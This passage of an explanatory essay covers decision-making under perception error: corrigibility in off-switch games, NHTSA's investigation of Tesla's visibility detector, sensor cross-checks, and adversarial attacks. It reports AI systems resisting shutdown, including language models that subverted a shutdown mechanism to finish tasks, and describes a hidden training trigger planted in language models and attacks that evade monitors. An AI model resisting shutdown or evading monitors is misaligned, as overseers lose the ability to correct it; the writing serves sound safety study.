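Calibration can help with perception error, which is a separate problem. If the assistant misread the type of code 40% of the time, the same plan would average only 0.95, and the assistant would do better to ask every time. An assistant that treated its readings as exact would keep running code without permission.

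In this example, letting the assistant report the type of code solves the problem. The person could then make every decision with full information, for an average result of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. But giving the person only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person could see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan was to ask every time. When she could see the whole number, the best plan was to run one type of code without asking. The average result rose from 1 to 1.33, but she lost the chance to stop the assistant in half of all cases.

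Garber and colleagues argue that a plan with the best average result in such a model could still be bad for the person, because the model's numbers may not capture everything she cares about.

### Objections and proposed repairs

Both games last one round. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider a game of 100 rounds in which the robot has two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it stays on and does nothing that round, because the other action may be good and 99 rounds remain. They fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "yes" and "shut down". A rational human would then say "shut down" only when no other action is worth proposing, so the robot would have no reason to refuse.

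They also point out that people find long plans hard to judge. A robot could ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that sought approval before picking up each mug would be too annoying to use. If a robot takes this annoyance into account, its best policy is to act without asking when it is reasonably sure. Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that when their robots fail, they typically pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the human has just rejected.

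In a comment on their article, one reader argued that human irrationality matters less than the robot having a wrong model of it. A robot that knows exactly how people err can still learn from what they do. With a wrong model, it can become certain of the wrong values and lose its reason to defer when it most needs correcting. The misread tea drinker is a small example. One of the article's authors agreed that the problem is severe and doubted that anyone could eliminate errors in models of people. The author preferred systems that tolerate such errors, perhaps by remaining uncertain about which model is right.

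The robot's list of possible goals can also be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios where programmers' errors in the reward model remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose the desk robot's programmers never considered that someone might care about the order of their papers. If the owner presses the off switch for that reason, no goal on the robot's list explains the press, so the robot may treat it as a mistake.

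*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies to an agent already trying to maximise the human's utility, and building such an agent is an unsolved problem. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those models have since been replaced, but the experiments show that an agent that has learned to be useful may still not defer to humans.

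Other researchers therefore want an agent to accept shutdown even when it is sure of its goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference and keeping the off switch working above the task reward, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them, and proves that this works in a single round of the partially observable game. Benavoli and colleagues also give the shutdown instruction absolute priority. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), this would not require any uncertainty about the goal.

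Giving strict priority to people's instructions protects them from an agent that has misread what they want, but it also makes the agent follow their mistaken instructions. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve that person better by acting on inferred preferences than by obeying every instruction. An agent that has misread the person's behaviour lacks a good model but may be just as confident. For example, a self-driving car that always obeyed its off switch would be safer for an adult whose destination it had misheard, but it would also stop if a toddler pressed the switch.

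## Sensors that fail unnoticed or are deceived

Every correction described so far needs an estimate of how wrong the sensor is. Engineers usually make that estimate in advance, and it may not apply once a camera enters fog. The warehouse robot became overconfident when dirt on its lens went unnoticed. An agent can check its own sensors as it runs, but the check can fail too. An attacker can also choose the errors, in which case past error rates don't predict them.

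### Tesla's visibility detector

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives the car while a person supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver in time.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which cars entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One car struck and killed a pedestrian. The agency first asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the question to whether the detector recognises poor visibility and warns the driver.

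NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA remains concerned about both the original and updated versions of the detector, and in March it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. There may have been more than nine crashes, because limitations in Tesla's data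 and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently. The detector's failure rate can't be calculated from these crashes, because NHTSA's summaries don't show how often the detector worked.

The March decision moved the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents for study. NHTSA has to take this step before it can seek a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026).

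In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks, in effect, for the detector's confusion matrix (its true alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences). It also asks how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust, and how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and alert the driver. Another request concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The agency also wants the records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception.

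Tesla says publicly that the driver is responsible. It describes FSD as partial automation that needs a fully attentive driver at all times, as NHTSA notes in a separate investigation of traffic violations. Newsday reports that Tesla argues it has repeatedly told drivers the system can't drive by itself. But an attentive driver can see the glare without knowing whether it is impairing the cameras, and NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known. The July letter also includes a question about whether a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate.

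Tesla said in April 2025 that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Outsiders can't easily assess its fuller defence. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential on the grounds that releasing them would help competitors. *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (NHTSA, 2025) records that one reply has no public version.

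NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about the individual crashes and the radar document. In early December 2026 the investigation was apparently still open, with no published decision on whether the detector is defective.

### Late warnings and false ones

A correct warning is useless if it comes too late. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) approaches a stopped vehicle. If the driver takes 2 seconds to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 60 + 64 = 124 metres to stop. The warning must therefore come at least 4.1 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at that speed. If it comes only 1 second before, the car hits the vehicle before the driver touches the brake, but the warning would still count as a successful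 detection.

Engineers can make a detector more sensitive, but then it raises more false alarms. Suppose visibility is too poor for the cameras in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. These are the results for two possible alarm thresholds:

| Threshold | Poor minutes detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 of 100 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 60 of 100 | 100 | 38% |

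Drivers would probably learn to ignore the first detector, and the second misses eight times as many dangerous minutes. In Tempe, Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking by a second because they feared false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether its efforts to reduce false detections and needless braking caused more misses.

### Comparing sensors with each other

The simplest way to check a sensor is to compare it with another sensor. Suppose a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with both a camera and a radar, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 metres. The difference between the two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the car raises an alarm whenever the readings differ by more than 1.5 metres, it will raise a false alarm in 0.27% of comparisons when both sensors are working normally. At ten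 comparisons a second, that is one or two false alarms a minute.

If fog makes the camera overstate distances by 1 metre, a single comparison has a 16% chance of revealing it. The average of 100 comparisons would reveal it almost every time, because the random error in that average has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. But collecting 100 comparisons takes ten seconds, and reaching the same precision takes longer if successive errors are correlated.

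When two sensors disagree, the car can't tell which one is wrong without a third sensor or some knowledge of how each one tends to fail. Comparing sensors also misses errors that affect both in the same way. For example, two cameras facing a low sun may both show an empty road when it isn't empty.

A system with only one kind of sensor can still compare its outputs over time, as the Tempe car could have done when its classifications kept changing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to robots that handle objects. At each moment, the robot plans several movements ahead, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts differ too much, a monitor reports a failure.

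That check can't detect when a robot consistently does the wrong thing, so a vision-language model also monitors whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two monitors detected 18% more failures than either did alone. The vision-language model is slower, so it suits failures that leave time to react, such as a robot wiping the wrong part of a table. It would be little help in a car about to hit something.

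### Predicting failures and recognising unfamiliar images

Engineers can also train a second model, a monitor, to predict when the perception model will fail. They run the perception model on images with known contents, mark its mistakes, and train the monitor to recognise the images that cause those mistakes. The monitor learns only the kinds of failure that appear in its training data.

An overall score can hide a monitor's weakness in one condition. Suppose a monitor catches 912 of 950 test failures in fog but only 10 of 50 in dust. Its sensitivity is 92% overall but 20% in dust. The number of dust examples in Tesla's training data therefore matters. A company that has trouble finding its own crashes, as Tesla told NHTSA it does, will also have fewer real failures to learn from.

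A test for unfamiliar inputs can be built without examples of failure. It scores each image by how much it differs from the training images and raises an alarm if the score is too high. Engineers can set the threshold with 999 ordinary images that the model hasn't trained on. If the alarm sounds only when a new image, added to those 999, has one of the ten highest scores, ordinary images will set it off 1% of the time on average. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so the test could still miss any number of dangerous images.

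The score itself can be misleading. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate how probable an image is. After training on small photographs of animals and vehicles, the models gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. One reason is that the house-number images vary less from pixel to pixel. Fog also smooths an image, so a test based on these probabilities might rate a foggy road as more ordinary than a clear one.

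Even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would miss some perception errors and flag some correct results. A model may miss a pedestrian on a street that looks just like its training images, and it may correctly identify an unusual vehicle.

### False signals and false confidence

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so an attacker can fake an object by sending false pulses. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied whether false pulses could make the perception software in Baidu's Apollo driving system report an obstacle just ahead on an empty road. Their attack succeeded about 75% of the time. In simulation, such an obstacle could make a moving car brake hard or keep a waiting car from setting off.

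Attackers can also hide real objects. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) removed 90% of a target obstacle's lidar points with a 92.7% success rate. Hiding real objects is more dangerous than adding fake ones if the car treats an absence of points as a clear road.

Some defences are built into the sensor. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) tested nine popular lidars and found that features of newer models, such as random variation in pulse timing, make it much harder to place a convincing false object. Attackers could still hide real objects from some of these newer models. A car can also compare the lidar with its cameras, so that an attacker has to deceive both consistently.

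Other attacks change the agent's confidence without changing its answer. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, altered images slightly so that classifiers became much more or much less confident while still giving the same labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made networks more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Engineers who monitored only accuracy would see no change in either case.

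An attacker can do harm by raising or lowering a robot's confidence. If the robot takes another picture whenever its confidence is below 0.7, raising its confidence can stop it from looking again, and lowering it can keep the robot taking pictures indefinitely.

Language models have the same weakness if an attacker can tamper with their training. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), Zeng, Jin and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that changed the probabilities a model gave to the options in multiple-choice questions without changing which option it rated most likely. The attack worked every time on the four models they tested. Developers can reduce this risk by controlling who contributes to the training data and by testing calibration as well as accuracy, although an ordinary calibration test won't contain the trigger.

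Monitors are weaker against an attacker who knows about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images and defeated all of them by designing images to deceive both the classifier and the detector. A monitor's success against old attacks is therefore poor evidence that it will detect new ones.

### Why chosen errors are different

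Random errors partly cancel, but an attacker can choose errors that all push the result the same way. Suppose a simple detector adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and reports a person if the total passes a threshold. If each pixel has an independent random error of +0.01 or −0.01, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. An attacker who matches the sign of each error to the sign of its weight changes the total by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1, 100 times as much.

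Although the random errors and the attacker's errors are the same size, a validation sample with random errors would make the detector look almost perfectly safe. If a person's score is 0.5 above the threshold, random error would have to be 50 standard deviations from its average to hide the person, while the attacker can hide them with half the permitted change.

An attacker who chooses a sensor's errors can undermine the corrections in earlier sections, because they assume that errors are random. A confusion matrix may show that a detector misses 10% of people, but an attacker can arrange for a particular person to be missed every time. SIMEX adds random noise, which doesn't resemble the attack. Averaging repeated readings doesn't help if the attacker causes the same error in each one.

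### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Engineers can assume a limit on the size of errors, instead of estimating how likely each one is, and choose the action with the best worst-case result within that limit. At the blind corner, keeping speed can delay the robot by 600 seconds, slowing down by 40 and taking another route by 30. If an attacker might have hidden a pallet, the other route is therefore the best choice under this rule. But if there is no attacker and the chance of a blockage is still 5%, the other route takes about 24 seconds longer on average than slowing down, and the robot loses that time at every corner.

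A robot with several sensors measuring the same quantity can use the median reading. If two of three rangefinders work correctly and read 5.0 and 5.1 metres, the median stays between those values whatever the third one reads. When all three work correctly and their errors are normally distributed, the median's standard deviation is about 16% larger than the mean's. The protection disappears if an attacker controls two of the three. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) proved in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* that nobody can reliably reconstruct a system's state if an attacker controls more than half of its sensors. Three identical lidars may offer little protection, because an attack that works on one probably works on all of them.

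For image classifiers, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common label as the answer.
3. Calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability of that label.
4. If p is above 0.5, no change to the original image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

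Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. "Guaranteed accuracy" is the share of images for which the answer was right and no change within the limit could alter it:

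| Noise (σ) | Accuracy without an attack | Limit on the change | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows a guarantee against larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Calculating the guarantee is also slow, since it took 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

Even the largest limit in the table is small. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 pixel values at the usual size, so a total change of 3.0, spread evenly, moves each value by less than 1% of its range. Fog, glare or a sticker on a sign can change an image far more. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, the mathematical guarantee holds for errors within the limit, but engineers have to decide whether real errors will stay there.

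### Acting when nobody knows the error

An agent can sometimes choose well without a good estimate of its error. At the blind corner, slowing down is the best choice on average whenever the chance of a blockage is between 0.7% and 72%. If the engineers know only that dust has made the detector unreliable and that the chance of a blockage is probably between 2% and 40%, the robot should slow down. It would need a better estimate only if the plausible range extended below 0.7% or above 72%.

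Slowing down also gives a sensor more time. The car that needed 124 metres to stop from 30 metres per second can stop within 40 metres from 13.5 metres per second, about 30 mph. In fog with 40 metres of visibility, that is the highest speed at which it can avoid a stationary obstacle. However, the car must detect that visibility is 40 metres, and on a motorway a slow car risks being hit from behind.

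For *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) built a robot car that used a neural network's collision predictions to drive fast in familiar surroundings. When an image looked unfamiliar, the car switched to a more cautious rule that didn't rely on the network, but this helps only if the car can tell which images are unfamiliar.

Asking a person helps if the person knows something the agent doesn't and has time to respond. Someone in a warehouse can walk over and look around the corner. A driver in thick fog may see no better than the camera, and one who has been reading messages may need several seconds to understand the scene. The car should therefore ask before it enters the fog, for example after a weather report, not after it has lost sight of the vehicle ahead.

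Adding a different kind of sensor takes longer but can remove the problem instead of working around it. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles and a radar misses 5%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss only 0.05% of obstacles. If 0.5% of obstacles are undetectable to both, the two together miss about 0.52%, which is ten times as many but still about half of what the camera misses alone. Engineers should therefore choose an additional sensor for how much its failures differ from those of the existing one, and a less accurate sensor may be the better addition. They also have to decide what the system does when the sensors disagree. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles but brake needlessly more often.

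An agent can most easily decline to act when waiting does little harm. If it can't confirm the total on a blurred invoice, for example, it can hold the payment until someone checks it. A moving car can't just wait, because even stopping means choosing where to stop. Its designers need to give it a way to reach a safe place without the failed sensor, and to make sure that an attacker can't easily force it to stop somewhere dangerous.
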